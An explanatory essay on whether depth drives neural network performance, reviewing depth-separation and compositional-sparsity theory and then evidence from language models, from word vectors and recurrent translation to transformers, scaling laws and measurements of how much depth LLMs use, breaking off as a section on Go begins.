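Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a function for which one extra layer is enough, provided there are many inputs. They compared two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer and an output layer, with three-layer networks. (Mukherjee and Talukdar count only hidden layers, so they describe this as a result about one layer and two.)

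For any large enough number of inputs d, Eldan and Shamir construct a function that a three-layer network can compute with a width proportional to d⁴·⁷⁵. They also construct a distribution of inputs on which every two-layer network with fewer than c × eᶜᵈ neurons approximates this function with an average squared error of at least c, where c is a fixed positive number. This holds for practically every activation function and for weights of any size.

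The function depends only on the input's distance from the origin, so the points (3, 4) and (5, 0), both at distance 5, get the same value. This suits a network with two hidden layers. The first hidden layer approximates the square of each input, much as the staircase of switches approximated x², and the sum of the squares gives the squared distance, 25 for both points. The second hidden layer then only has to compute a function of that one number.

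In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron's output changes in only one direction, like the height of a sheet of corrugated iron. To produce a pattern of round ripples, the network has to add together the outputs of neurons that change in many different directions. A moderate number of directions is enough in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions any manageable number of neurons leaves almost all directions uncovered.

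Eldan and Shamir make this precise with the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different directions and frequencies. The waves of a two-layer network with k hidden neurons all lie in k narrow tubes, one along each neuron's direction. Far from the centre, where the high frequencies are, these tubes cover only about k × e⁻ᵈ of the space, where d is the number of inputs. The target function equals +1 on some thin shells around the origin and −1 on others, and it has many high-frequency waves spread evenly over all directions. The network misses most of them unless k is exponentially large in d. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019) describes a simpler proof of a similar result by Amit Daniely, which assumes that the weights are not too large.

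The three-layer network is small only in that its width does not grow exponentially with the input dimension d. For a handwritten digit image of 784 pixels, d⁴·⁷⁵ is about 6 × 10¹³ neurons. A smaller network may well be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Theorists have proved strong separations of this kind mainly between two and three layers. Nakhleh and Nowak explain why going further is hard, citing a 2020 result by Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir. Under mild conditions, separating four or more layers from some larger fixed number would also prove major results about the limits of circuits made of simple threshold gates, which complexity theorists have not managed to prove. So theorists don't yet know whether some functions need exponentially larger networks with five layers than with eight, the depths of LeNet-5 and AlexNet.

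### Functions made of small functions

Another approach starts from a kind of structure that real tasks might have. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, consider functions built in stages out of functions of only a few inputs. Their example has eight inputs:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈))).

Four functions each take two neighbouring inputs, two more each combine a pair of those results, and a seventh combines the outputs of those two. None of the seven functions has more than two inputs, a property later called compositional sparsity.

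A deep network can copy the structure by giving each small function its own group of neurons. Suppose the network has to be accurate to within ε, and the functions have m continuous derivatives, so a larger m means a smoother function. Leaving out constant factors, the number of neurons needed with n inputs is

- ε⁻ⁿᐟᵐ for a shallow network
- (n − 1) × ε⁻²ᐟᵐ for a deep network that matches the structure.

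With eight inputs, ε = 0.1 and m = 1, that comes to 100 million neurons for the shallow network and 700 for the deep one. For smoother functions with m = 2, the counts are 10,000 and 70. The shallow network's size grows exponentially with the number of inputs, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. The deep network avoids this because each part of it takes no more than two inputs. Errors in the early groups carry over into later ones, but they stay small because the functions are smooth.

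The two formulas don't prove that shallow networks do badly on compositional functions as a whole class. The shallow rate is the best possible for smooth functions of n inputs in general, but a few compositional functions are much easier. The sum of eight numbers is a chain of small additions, and a shallow network can compute it with two ReLU neurons. Poggio and colleagues think it natural to assume that shallow networks do badly on compositional functions too, and they point to examples such as Telgarsky's.

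Poggio and colleagues also conclude that convolutional networks owe their advantage to locality, meaning that each neuron sees only a small patch, and not to sharing weights across positions. In LeCun's small experiment with digits, sharing weights helped far more than restricting each neuron to a patch, but the networks differed in how well they generalised, which approximation theory does not cover. All of them fitted their training images perfectly, so all of them could represent a good enough function.

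### Trained networks have few pieces

The sawtooth shows what a deep network can do with carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied what networks do with the weights they have in practice. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within each region, the same neurons are on and the output is a linear function of the input. The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

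Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of regions in a network with random weights has an upper limit that depends on the number of neurons and inputs and not on the depth. In a given volume of input space, the limit is in proportion to

(T × number of neurons)ⁿ / n!,

where n is the number of inputs and T is a constant that depends on the spread of the weights and biases. Along a straight line through the input space, according to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), the average grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Twenty neurons in ten layers would therefore typically give something like 20 pieces, where Telgarsky's weights give 1,024.

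Training doesn't change the number of regions much. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks of various shapes on handwritten digits and counted the regions on flat slices through the input space, each containing two training images. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons, or 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20 neurons. Over 20 passes through the data, it dipped slightly and then recovered. Even networks that had to memorise random labels, where more regions would have helped, ended up with about as many as they started with.

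To create many regions, a neuron has to switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes, which takes either very steep slopes or closely coordinated weights. Random weights rarely have these properties, and gradient descent seems to have trouble finding them. Networks with many regions are also fragile. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 removed most of the regions from a network designed to have many. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) shows that small enough changes to the weights never reduce the number of regions, though networks with many regions may still be very rare.

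This is a serious problem for the idea that deep networks outperform shallow ones because they have exponentially many pieces. It is less of a problem for the argument from compositional sparsity, which doesn't depend on having many pieces. Two networks with the same number of pieces can compute very different functions, and in a deep network many later features can reuse one early feature.

### Expressing a function and learning it

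Theorems about what a network can represent apply "before training is considered", as Zhao (2026) puts it in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Experiments with shallow networks that copy deep ones had already shown that training can miss good weights. Training could miss them in deep networks too, and the functions that only deep networks can represent may be the hardest to learn.

In 2019, Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz studied data with a fractal structure, which has coarse features and increasingly fine details. Deep networks can represent such data much more efficiently than shallow ones. But Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that when the labels depend mostly on the fine details, gradient descent is likely to fail on the deep network too. In some of their cases, a deep network could learn the task only if a shallower one could already approximate it fairly well, and they conjectured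 that this holds in general.

Suppose each of eight inputs is 1 or −1 at random, and the correct output is their product. Seven of the inputs aren't enough to predict the product better than chance, so a network that uses only some of the inputs does no better than one that uses none. The error therefore gives gradient descent almost no information about how to improve the network until it combines all eight.

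### A function that deep networks can learn

Ren, Wang and Lee replied to this argument in July 2026. Their paper, *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, describes functions that shallow networks can't approximate but that a deep network can provably learn from examples. Earlier results of this kind mostly compared two-layer networks with three-layer ones.

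Their main example is the deep quadratic function. With eight inputs, each 1 or −1, it has three levels:

- f₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- f₂ = x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- f₃ = x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The function is f = (f₁/2 + f₂/√2 + f₃)/√3. The divisors make each level account for a third of the function's variance. The last level, f₃, is the product of all eight inputs, which is nearly impossible to learn by itself, but f also includes the simpler terms f₁ and f₂ that lead up to it.

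Each layer of a deep network only has to multiply pairs of results from the layer before, as for the input 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1:

| Layer | What it computes | Values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Products of two inputs | −1, 1, 1, −1 | f₁ = 0 |
| 2 | Products of four inputs | −1, −1 | f₂ = −2 |
| 3 | Product of all eight | 1 | f₃ = 1 |

The output is (0 − 1.41 + 1)/1.73, or about −0.24. With d inputs there are log₂ d levels, so 1,024 inputs need ten levels and a million need about twenty. In the general version, the inputs can be paired in any way at each level, and the network has to learn which pairs matter.

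Training finds the products one layer at a time. The first layer is trained to predict f from products of at most two inputs. Over random inputs, f times x₁x₂ averages 0.29, while f times x₁x₃ averages 0, because different products of random signs are uncorrelated. Training therefore gives x₁x₂ a substantial weight and x₁x₃ a weight close to zero, and it sets very small weights to exactly zero. The four surviving products go to the second layer along with the original inputs. The second layer can then find x₁x₂x₃x₄ as a product of just two of its inputs, and the third layer can find the product of all eight original inputs in the same way.

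This avoids an infeasible search. With 1,024 inputs, a learner has to consider about 2.1 million products at each layer, whereas searching for the right products directly would mean choosing from about 10³⁰⁸ combinations of inputs.

Ren and colleagues prove that the method works for a larger class, the hierarchical staircase functions. These are sums of products in which every larger product combines a few smaller ones, each either a single input or another term in the sum. The product of all eight inputs alone is not in the class, because the sum has no intermediate products to build it from. With high probability, the network learns any function in the class to any desired accuracy, and the number of neurons, examples and computing steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

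They also prove a lower bound for networks with a fixed number of layers. Once d is large enough, such a network's typical error on a deep quadratic function is at least 0.25, where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. The proof replaces each activation function with a polynomial. Feeding polynomials into one another multiplies their degrees, so a few layers give a polynomial of fairly low degree, which can't capture products of very many inputs. But at least a third of the function's variance comes from products of √d or more inputs. As in the sawtooth example, composition does something that adding neurons can't, but this time the training procedure can find the composition.

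Both halves of the result need strong assumptions. The lower bound requires that

- the width grows at most polynomially with d
- the weights of each layer can stretch a signal only by a limited factor
- the activation functions are very smooth, which includes the sigmoid and tanh but excludes the ReLU.

The theorem's conditions, as written, limit the weights so severely that in a network with two hidden layers, a layer can double the size of a signal only if there are more than 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ inputs. The theorem describes what happens as the number of inputs grows without bound, and does not apply to networks of any practical size.

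The learning guarantee assumes that all combinations of inputs are equally likely. The network is also unusual in that its layers multiply their inputs directly and pass on only the products with nonzero weights. Training adjusts one weight at a time and finishes each layer before starting the next, which is closer to Hinton's layer-by-layer pretraining than to backpropagation through the whole network. For eight inputs and an error of 0.1, the formula in the guarantee gives hundreds of billions of examples per layer, before an unspecified constant, although eight inputs have only 256 possible combinations. The number actually needed is surely far smaller. Ren and colleagues name ordinary end-to-end training and more standard networks as the next step.

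Their result shows that the gap between what a network can express and what it can learn isn't inevitable. It also suggests that a deep network can learn what a shallow one can't express when the simpler parts of the task already give some information about the answer. This is largely compatible with Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's argument, since the failures they describe occur when nearly all the information is in the fine details.

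### Photographs, sentences and Go

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that compositional sparsity explains the success of deep networks in general. They prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this structure. This is because a computer's circuits consist of gates with only a few inputs each, and an efficient calculation needs a manageable number of gates. For example, if a program can label photographs efficiently, the labelling is compositionally sparse.

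The result is too broad to explain much about any particular task. Encryption is also efficient to compute, and cryptographers rely on nobody being able to learn it from examples. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 1986 result that some small circuits can't be learned efficiently if a standard kind of secure cryptography exists. Their theorem also applies to tasks that a shallow network handles well, so it can't show that a task needs depth.

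For photographs, the theory fits some of the experimental results. Zeiler and Fergus found a progression from corners to dog faces, which looks like a function made of local parts. Depth hardly helped Urban's student networks without convolution, as one might expect if the benefit depends on each layer combining small neighbourhoods. The early steps also seem informative, since a patch of fur already makes a dog more likely than a truck. But a picture's pixels are nothing like independent random signs, and a hierarchy needn't be very deep. If each layer combined nine neighbouring values into one, five layers would cover all 50,176 pixel positions in AlexNet's input. This could justify a handful of layers, but it gives no reason to use 152.

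Sentences also have parts within parts, since words form phrases and phrases form clauses. Danhofer and colleagues add that each word usually depends on only a few earlier ones, but these may be far apart, and which ones matter changes from sentence to sentence. A fixed tree like the one with eight inputs is therefore a poor model. They suggest that transformers solve this by choosing which earlier words to use for each word. This explanation is plausible, but none of the theorems above proves it.

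Go fits the theory least well. The exact value of a position depends on the best move, the best reply, and so on to the end of the game. This is a very deep composition, but each step may have to compare hundreds of moves, and the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead. Nobody knows an efficient way to calculate perfect play on boards of every size, so the theorem about efficient computation doesn't cover it. A network that evaluates a position without searching ahead has to learn an approximation that takes less computation, and the theory doesn't determine how many layers that requires.

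## Did depth drive the records in language processing?

Within two years of AlexNet, almost every entry in the ImageNet contest was a deep convolutional network. Neural networks took longer to dominate language processing, and their early successes there came from networks with at most two hidden layers. Researchers did not have clear evidence that extra layers helped until around 2014, when they began to translate whole sentences with neural networks.

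### Word vectors

Before 2008, most language programs fed hand-designed features to a linear classifier, as the Fisher vector systems did for photographs. *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* (Collobert and Weston, 2008) replaced these features with word vectors. A word vector is a list of, say, 50 numbers that represents a word, and training adjusts these numbers like any other weights.

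The number of layers above the vectors depended on the task. For marking words as nouns, verbs and so on, the network had no hidden layer, and its error of 2.95% was about as low as anyone's. The hardest of the tasks was to work out who did what to whom, for example that John is the eater in "John ate the apple". For this, the network had a convolutional layer that processed three words at a time, followed by one fully connected hidden layer.

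Their largest gain came from unlabelled text. They took 11-word passages from Wikipedia, which had 631 million words, and made false copies by replacing the middle word with a random one. They then trained a network, which represented each word as a vector, to score the real passages higher. After a week of training on one computer, the closest vectors to "france" were those of "spain", "italy" and "russia", and the closest to "xbox" was "playstation". Sharing these vectors with the who-did-what network cut its error from 17.33% to 14.30%. The network had the same layers with and without the Wikipedia vectors, so depth explains none of this gain. Their own earlier network, from 2007, had an error of 16.36%, and a leading method that relied on a grammatical analysis of each sentence had 16.54%.

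Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, went further and removed the hidden layer. Their programs became known as word2vec. One version predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four words after it. The other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the middle one.

The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose the network uses eight context words, 640 numbers per word, 640 hidden neurons and a vocabulary of 82,000 words, arranged as a tree so that choosing a word takes about 16 yes-or-no decisions. The number of weights involved in each training example is then

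- 8 × 640 + 8 × 640 × 640 + 640 × 16, or about 3.3 million, with the hidden layer
- 8 × 640 + 640 × 16, or about 15,000, without it.

To test the vectors, Mikolov and colleagues asked questions such as which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". The program computes the vector for "biggest" minus "big" plus "small" and finds the word whose vector is closest to the result. All the networks in the table learned from the same 320 million words.

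| Network | Hidden layer | Questions about meaning | Questions about grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent language model | Yes | 9% | 36% |
| Language model with a fixed window | Yes | 23% | 53% |
| word2vec, averaged context | No | 24% | 64% |
| word2vec, skip-gram | No | 55% | 59% |

The method that needed less computation could also be trained on far more text. With 600 numbers representing each word, the averaging version answered 24% of the questions correctly after training on 24 million words and 50% after 783 million. The test covers single words, so it provides little evidence about whether a hidden layer helps with whole sentences.

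### Ten hidden neurons against 29 layers

In 2016, Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues at Facebook tried to repeat the success of very deep image networks on text. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* describes networks like VGG that read a text letter by letter and classify it by topic or by how many stars a reviewer gave. On the largest collection, three million Amazon reviews, the error fell from 37.95% with nine convolutional layers to 37.00% with 29. On Yelp reviews, going from 29 layers to 49 raised the test error from 35.3% to 37.4% and also raised the training error, the same degradation that Kaiming He's group had found with photographs. Residual connections lowered the 49-layer network's error to 36.2%, still worse than the 29-layer network without them.

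A month later, another Facebook group published a program called fastText, described in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016). The program represented each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, by a vector of only ten numbers, then averaged the vectors and passed the result to a linear classifier. Johnson and Zhang (2016) tested a network with a single convolutional layer that read words instead of letters in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization*.

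| Collection | Training texts | fastText | One convolutional layer, words | 29 convolutional layers, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News by topic | 120,000 | 7.5% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| Yelp, one to five stars | 650,000 | 36.1% | 34.2% | 35.3% |
| Yahoo questions by topic | 1.4 million | 27.7% | 26.1% | 26.6% |
| Amazon, one to five stars | 3 million | 39.8% | 37.5% | 37.0% |

The single-layer network had a lower test error than the 29-layer one on seven of the eight collections that Conneau and colleagues had used. fastText was slightly worse overall, but it took one to ten seconds for a pass through the training texts on an ordinary processor, while the 29-layer network took 51 minutes to seven hours on a GPU.

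Johnson and Zhang warned that their comparison was not rigorous. Their network had 45 million weights, compared with the deep network's 4.6 million, mostly because it needed weights for each of 30,000 words. The deep network read letters, so it also had to learn spelling before it could learn anything about reviews. *Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification?* (2017) supports the idea that this was a disadvantage. Deep networks beat shallow ones when both read letters, but a shallow, wide network reading words could beat a very deep one reading letters.

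The single layer's advantage shrank as the collections grew, and on the three million Amazon reviews the deep network did better. Joulin and colleagues also doubted that such simple tasks were the right test of deep networks. A program can often tell a positive review from a negative one by spotting a few words, but that would not be enough for translation.

### Translation with stacked recurrent networks

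Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet, moved to Google and turned to translation. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), he, Vinyals and Le used two LSTM networks, each with four layers of 1,000 cells. One read an English sentence and condensed it into 8,000 numbers, and the other wrote a French sentence from those numbers, one word at a time.

Sutskever and colleagues found that each added layer lowered the perplexity by nearly 10%. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, so a perplexity of 5 is equivalent to guessing among five equally likely words. At that rate, a four-layer network's perplexity would be about 27% lower than a one-layer network's. But each layer also added 2,000 numbers to the network's representation of the sentence, which they suggested was "possibly" the reason for the gain. They reported no result for a single, much wider layer,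 which would have been the natural control.

Feeding in the English words in reverse order helped about as much as adding two layers. It put the first English words right before the first French ones, so the error signal had a shorter distance to travel. Perplexity fell from 5.8 to 4.7, and the BLEU score, which compares a translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Phrase-based systems, which pieced translations together from tables of short phrases, had reached 33.3 on this test. The neural approach beat that score only by averaging five networks, which gave 34.8.

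*Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reported further gains from depth, averaging about one BLEU point per additional layer in a comparison of networks with three, four and six layers.

In 2016 Google replaced its phrase-based translation service with a neural one that had eight layers for reading and eight for writing. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, say that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight, so they added residual connections. To train the network, they spread the layers of each copy across eight GPUs and usually trained about ten copies at once. On simple sentences, human judges found 60% fewer errors in the new system's translations than in the old one's. The new system also broke rare words into pieces and used attention, so depth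 alone does not explain the improvement.

Attention gives the writing network a new weighted average of the reading network's outputs for each word it writes, instead of one fixed summary. Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017), in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, used 250,000 GPU hours to test changes to an English–German system, one setting at a time. Their baseline had a reading network with one layer in each direction and a writing network with two layers.

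| Change | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8 |
| Reading network with two layers in each direction | 21.9 |
| Reading network with four layers in each direction | 21.3 |
| Writing network with four layers | 22.4 |
| Writing network with eight layers | 1.4 |
| The same, with residual connections between all layers | 21.0 |
| LSTM in place of a simpler type of cell | 22.2 |
| No attention | 10.0 or 11.6 |

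Removing attention lowered the score by at least ten points, while the best change in depth raised it by 0.6. The eight-layer writing network scored almost nothing because its training failed. Britz and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout and stopped every run after 2.5 million steps, which probably put the deeper networks at a disadvantage. They thought that better training methods were needed, so the table suggests only that, with the methods of 2017, recurrent translation networks had little to gain beyond a few layers. *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (2019) reports that in predicting the next word, too, the gains from stacking LSTM layers stopped at four, and the best network had two very wide layers.

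### The transformer

In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and others at Google dropped recurrence and built the transformer, a network based mainly on attention. Nearly all language models since then have used some version of it.

A transformer is a stack of identical-looking blocks, each with its own weights. Every word enters as a vector h, and each block changes it in two steps:

h′ = h + attention(h)

new h = h′ + network(h′)

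The attention step adds information from other words to each word's vector. In "the dog barked because it was hungry", the scores for "it" might be 3 with "dog", 1 with "barked" and 0 with "because". Softmax turns these into weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the values for the three words are 5, 2 and 0, the attention step adds about 4.4 to the vector for "it", mostly from "dog". The next step is a network with one hidden layer that processes each word separately. The two steps form a block, and each has its own weights and residual connection, so a count of blocks is not comparable with AlexNet's eight layers.

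Vaswani and colleagues used six blocks for reading and six for writing. They tried other depths on the same English–German test sentences as Britz's group. Two blocks gave a BLEU score of 23.7, four gave 25.3, six gave 25.8 and eight gave 25.5. Doubling the width of the hidden layers inside the six blocks gave 26.2. Depth helped up to a point, but even the two-block transformer did better than any recurrent network in the table above, though this comparison is rough because the two groups prepared their data differently.

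In one sense the transformer made language networks shallower. In a recurrent network that reads 1,000 words, the error signal from the last word passes back through 1,000 steps to reach the first. In a transformer with 12 blocks, it passes through at most 12, because attention connects any two words directly. Britz and colleagues had already suspected that attention worked mainly as a shortcut for the error signal.

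### Parallel training and pretraining

This shortcut also suits GPUs. A recurrent network has to process words in order, so a GPU's many cores can't work on them all at once. During training, a transformer processes all the words of a text at once, and only its blocks have to run in order. Researchers could therefore train on much more text in the same time, and the obvious source was unlabeled text.

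In 2018, Alec Radford and others at OpenAI trained a transformer with 12 blocks to predict the next word in thousands of books, then trained it further on labelled examples of particular tasks. This was GPT, the first of the series. Their ablation compares pretraining with the choice of network:

| Network | Pretrained on books | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 12 blocks | Yes | 74.7 |
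| Transformer, 12 blocks | No | 59.9 |
| LSTM, one layer | Yes | 69.1 |

The one-layer LSTM with pretraining beat the 12-block transformer without it by nine points. Depth still helped, since the pretrained transformer beat the pretrained LSTM by 5.6 points, although the two differed in more than depth. Radford's group also found that copying more of the pretrained blocks into the network for a new task kept improving the result, up to all 12.

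The effect of depth is easier to see in Google's BERT, another pretrained transformer from 2018. Jacob Devlin and colleagues tested several sizes on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With a width of 768, accuracy was 77.9% with three blocks, 81.9% with six and 84.4% with 12. Widening the 12-block network to 1,024 raised accuracy to 85.7%, and doubling the number of blocks to 24 at that width raised it to 86.6%. By the usual formula for a transformer's size, the widening added roughly 70 million weights and the doubling about 150 million. So the first few blocks mattered a great deal, but beyond 12 blocks, extra width improved accuracy more per added weight than extra depth did.

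At the same depth, training on more text can also help more than adding weights. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two language models that had 80 blocks each and took about the same computation to train. Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion words and word pieces, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion. On a broad test of exam questions, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%.

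### Total size or shape

Published language models have become deeper since 2017, but they have grown much more in other ways.

| Model | Year | Blocks | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 2017 | 6 + 6 | 512 | 65 million |
| GPT | 2018 | 12 | 768 | 117 million |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 175 billion |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 126 | 16,384 | 405 billion |

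The number of weights in the blocks is about 12 × blocks × width². Between GPT and GPT-3, the number of blocks grew by a factor of 8 and the width by a factor of 16, so the added depth multiplied the weights by 8 and the added width multiplied them by 256. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but only 61 blocks, fewer than GPT-3. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish the number of blocks in their leading models.

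In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others, then mostly at OpenAI, trained many transformers of different shapes and sizes to find out what determines the test loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. They found that the loss depends mainly on the total number of weights, excluding the word vectors, and follows a power law:

loss ∝ (number of weights)^−0.076.

Networks with ten times as many weights had about 16% lower loss. For a given number of weights, the loss was about the same whatever the number of blocks, except that networks with a single block or an extreme ratio of depth to width did clearly worse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that depth was the main cause of progress in language models, though it supports the weaker claim that one block is not enough.

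Yoav Levine and colleagues gave a theoretical reason the same year. They proved that adding blocks makes a transformer vastly more expressive only until the depth reaches roughly the base-3 logarithm of the width, which is about six blocks for a width of 768. Beyond that point, depth and width contribute about equally. In their experiments with networks of 6 to 48 blocks, the useful depth was greater than the formula gives, but deeper networks still beat shallower ones of equal size only when they were wide enough. Their measurements suggested that GPT-3 would have been slightly better with about 80 wider blocks instead of its 96.

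### How much of their depth do language models use?

Each block adds to a running total, so researchers can measure what each one contributes. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did this mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 blocks, and checked their findings on other Llama models and on Alibaba's Qwen 3. Most of the tests used school mathematics problems, because earlier work had found that removing blocks harms performance on mathematics most.

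They first compared the size of each block's addition with the size of the running total. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network and dropped sharply around the middle. They then ran the same text with and without one block. Skipping an early block changed what many later blocks computed, while skipping one in the second half barely affected the later blocks but still changed the prediction of the next word. Skipping a block in the second half only for the earlier words in a text had almost no effect on the later words.

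Finally, Csordás and colleagues turned the running total after each block into a prediction, as if the network ended there. From about the middle of the network on, the five most likely words increasingly matched those in the final prediction. The researchers concluded that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next word and does not build new results on earlier ones.

A deeper model might still compute things that a shallower one cannot. To check, researchers trained 1,344 linear maps, one from each of the 28 blocks of a small Qwen 2.5 model to each of the 48 blocks of a larger one. Blocks at the same relative height matched best, so the middle of the small model predicted the middle of the large one. The larger model seemed to spread similar work over more steps. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and Qwen 3 32B was an exception to the general pattern because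 it used all its blocks.

Nevertheless, among 132 models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones tended to score better, even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for width and model family. They took this as clear evidence that depth makes models better. But they did not control for the amount of training text, and developers usually train deeper models on more of it. Some of the apparent effect of depth may therefore come from the extra text.

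Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured the effective depth of four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They defined this as the block where the network switches from erasing information in the running total to strengthening it, or where the prediction comes close to the final one, by either of two measures. The table gives the results for school mathematics.

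| Parameters | Blocks | Switch from erasing to strengthening | Distance to the final prediction has halved | Likeliest words begin to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 32 | 41 | 45 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 | 58 | 60 |

By the first measure, the effective depth is about 70 to 75% of the blocks at every size, so larger models use more blocks but also leave more for fine adjustments. By the last measure, the models use nearly all their depth. The amount of wasted depth therefore depends heavily on the definition, and Hu and colleagues admit that their measures are somewhat unstable. One small model had an effective depth of 1 by one measure and 23 by another on the same problems.

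Neither group found that harder problems use more blocks. Hu and colleagues measured similar depths for everyday common sense, school mathematics and competition mathematics. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers used a small trained probe at each block to trace the predictions inside four older models, including Llama 3 8B, which has 32 blocks. The early blocks' predictions were mostly very common words. In one model, the ten most common words and symbols made up over 75% of the first block's predictions but only about a third of the final ones. Words such as "the" became the top prediction around block 5 on average, and nouns and verbs nearer block 20. For answers made of three word pieces, such as "New York City", one model's prediction settled on the first piece around block 27, the second around block 20 and the third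 around block 12.

Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of difficulty. Gupta and colleagues asked at what depth a network can predict an individual word, and some words are easy to predict, such as "City" after "New York". The other two groups asked whether a network uses more of its depth on problems with more steps. A network could predict easy words in its early blocks and still use the same number of blocks for every mathematics problem.

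### Making later blocks do more

Later blocks contribute less, probably in part because the running total keeps growing. If every block adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the total has a length of about 2 after four blocks and 8 after 64. The fifth block then adds a vector half as long as the total, and the 65th adds one only an eighth as long. Training could compensate by making the later weights larger, but most developers penalize large weights, which discourages this.

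Wenfang Sun and colleagues proposed a remedy in "The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models" (2025). They divide the input to each block by the square root of the block's number, so that the total grows less. They report better results from the same training for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Another approach is to use the same weights in every block, so that a skill learned in an early block is also available later. Csordás and colleagues compared a model of this kind, MoEUT, with an ordinary transformer of similar size on arithmetic. MoEUT used more of its depth but did not reliably give better answers. When the models were trained to predict only the answers, MoEUT solved 63% of problems longer than those in training, and the transformer solved 48%. When they were trained to predict the questions as well, MoEUT solved 36% and the transformer 41%.

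### Written reasoning in place of more blocks

A transformer has a fixed number of blocks, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it outputs a word. It then reads that word as part of its input, so written reasoning works like extra depth without extra weights. If a model with 80 blocks writes 1,000 words of reasoning before it answers, the last word can depend on a chain of up to 80,000 blocks.

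Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that the difference can be large. A transformer with a fixed number of blocks that answers directly can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. If the same kind of transformer first writes T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. A typical example is squaring a number and taking a remainder 1,000 times, because each step needs the previous result and nobody knows a general shortcut. Like the approximation theorems, the proof shows that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. The written steps may also make training easier, much as the intermediate terms do in Ren and colleagues' learning theorem.

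Text carries much less information than a model's internal state, however. Each word piece from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, whereas the running total inside Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 numbers per piece. Csordás and colleagues add that people rarely write out their arithmetic, so a model trained only on ordinary text sees few examples of when to reason at length.

Hu and colleagues compared ordinary Qwen 2.5 models with versions that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to write long chains of reasoning. Both models in each pair have the same number of blocks, and the reasoning version used no more of them. At 32 billion parameters, the effective depth by the first measure was 42 for the reasoning version and 46 for the base model. The reasoning versions are much better at hard mathematics, and since they did not use more depth, the improvement must come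 from the longer text and the training.

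## Did depth drive the records in Go?

A language model can make up for a fixed number of blocks by writing out its reasoning. Go programs have long done something similar by searching through possible continuations before choosing a move. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. It combined deep networks with search, so we can't tell from the win alone how much the networks contributed, or how much their depth mattered.

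### Why search alone was not enough

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A group of stones with no empty point next to it comes off the board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that chess has about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns per game, while Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game. That gives more than 10¹²³ possible sequences of moves in chess and nearly 10³⁶⁰ in Go, so no program can check them all.

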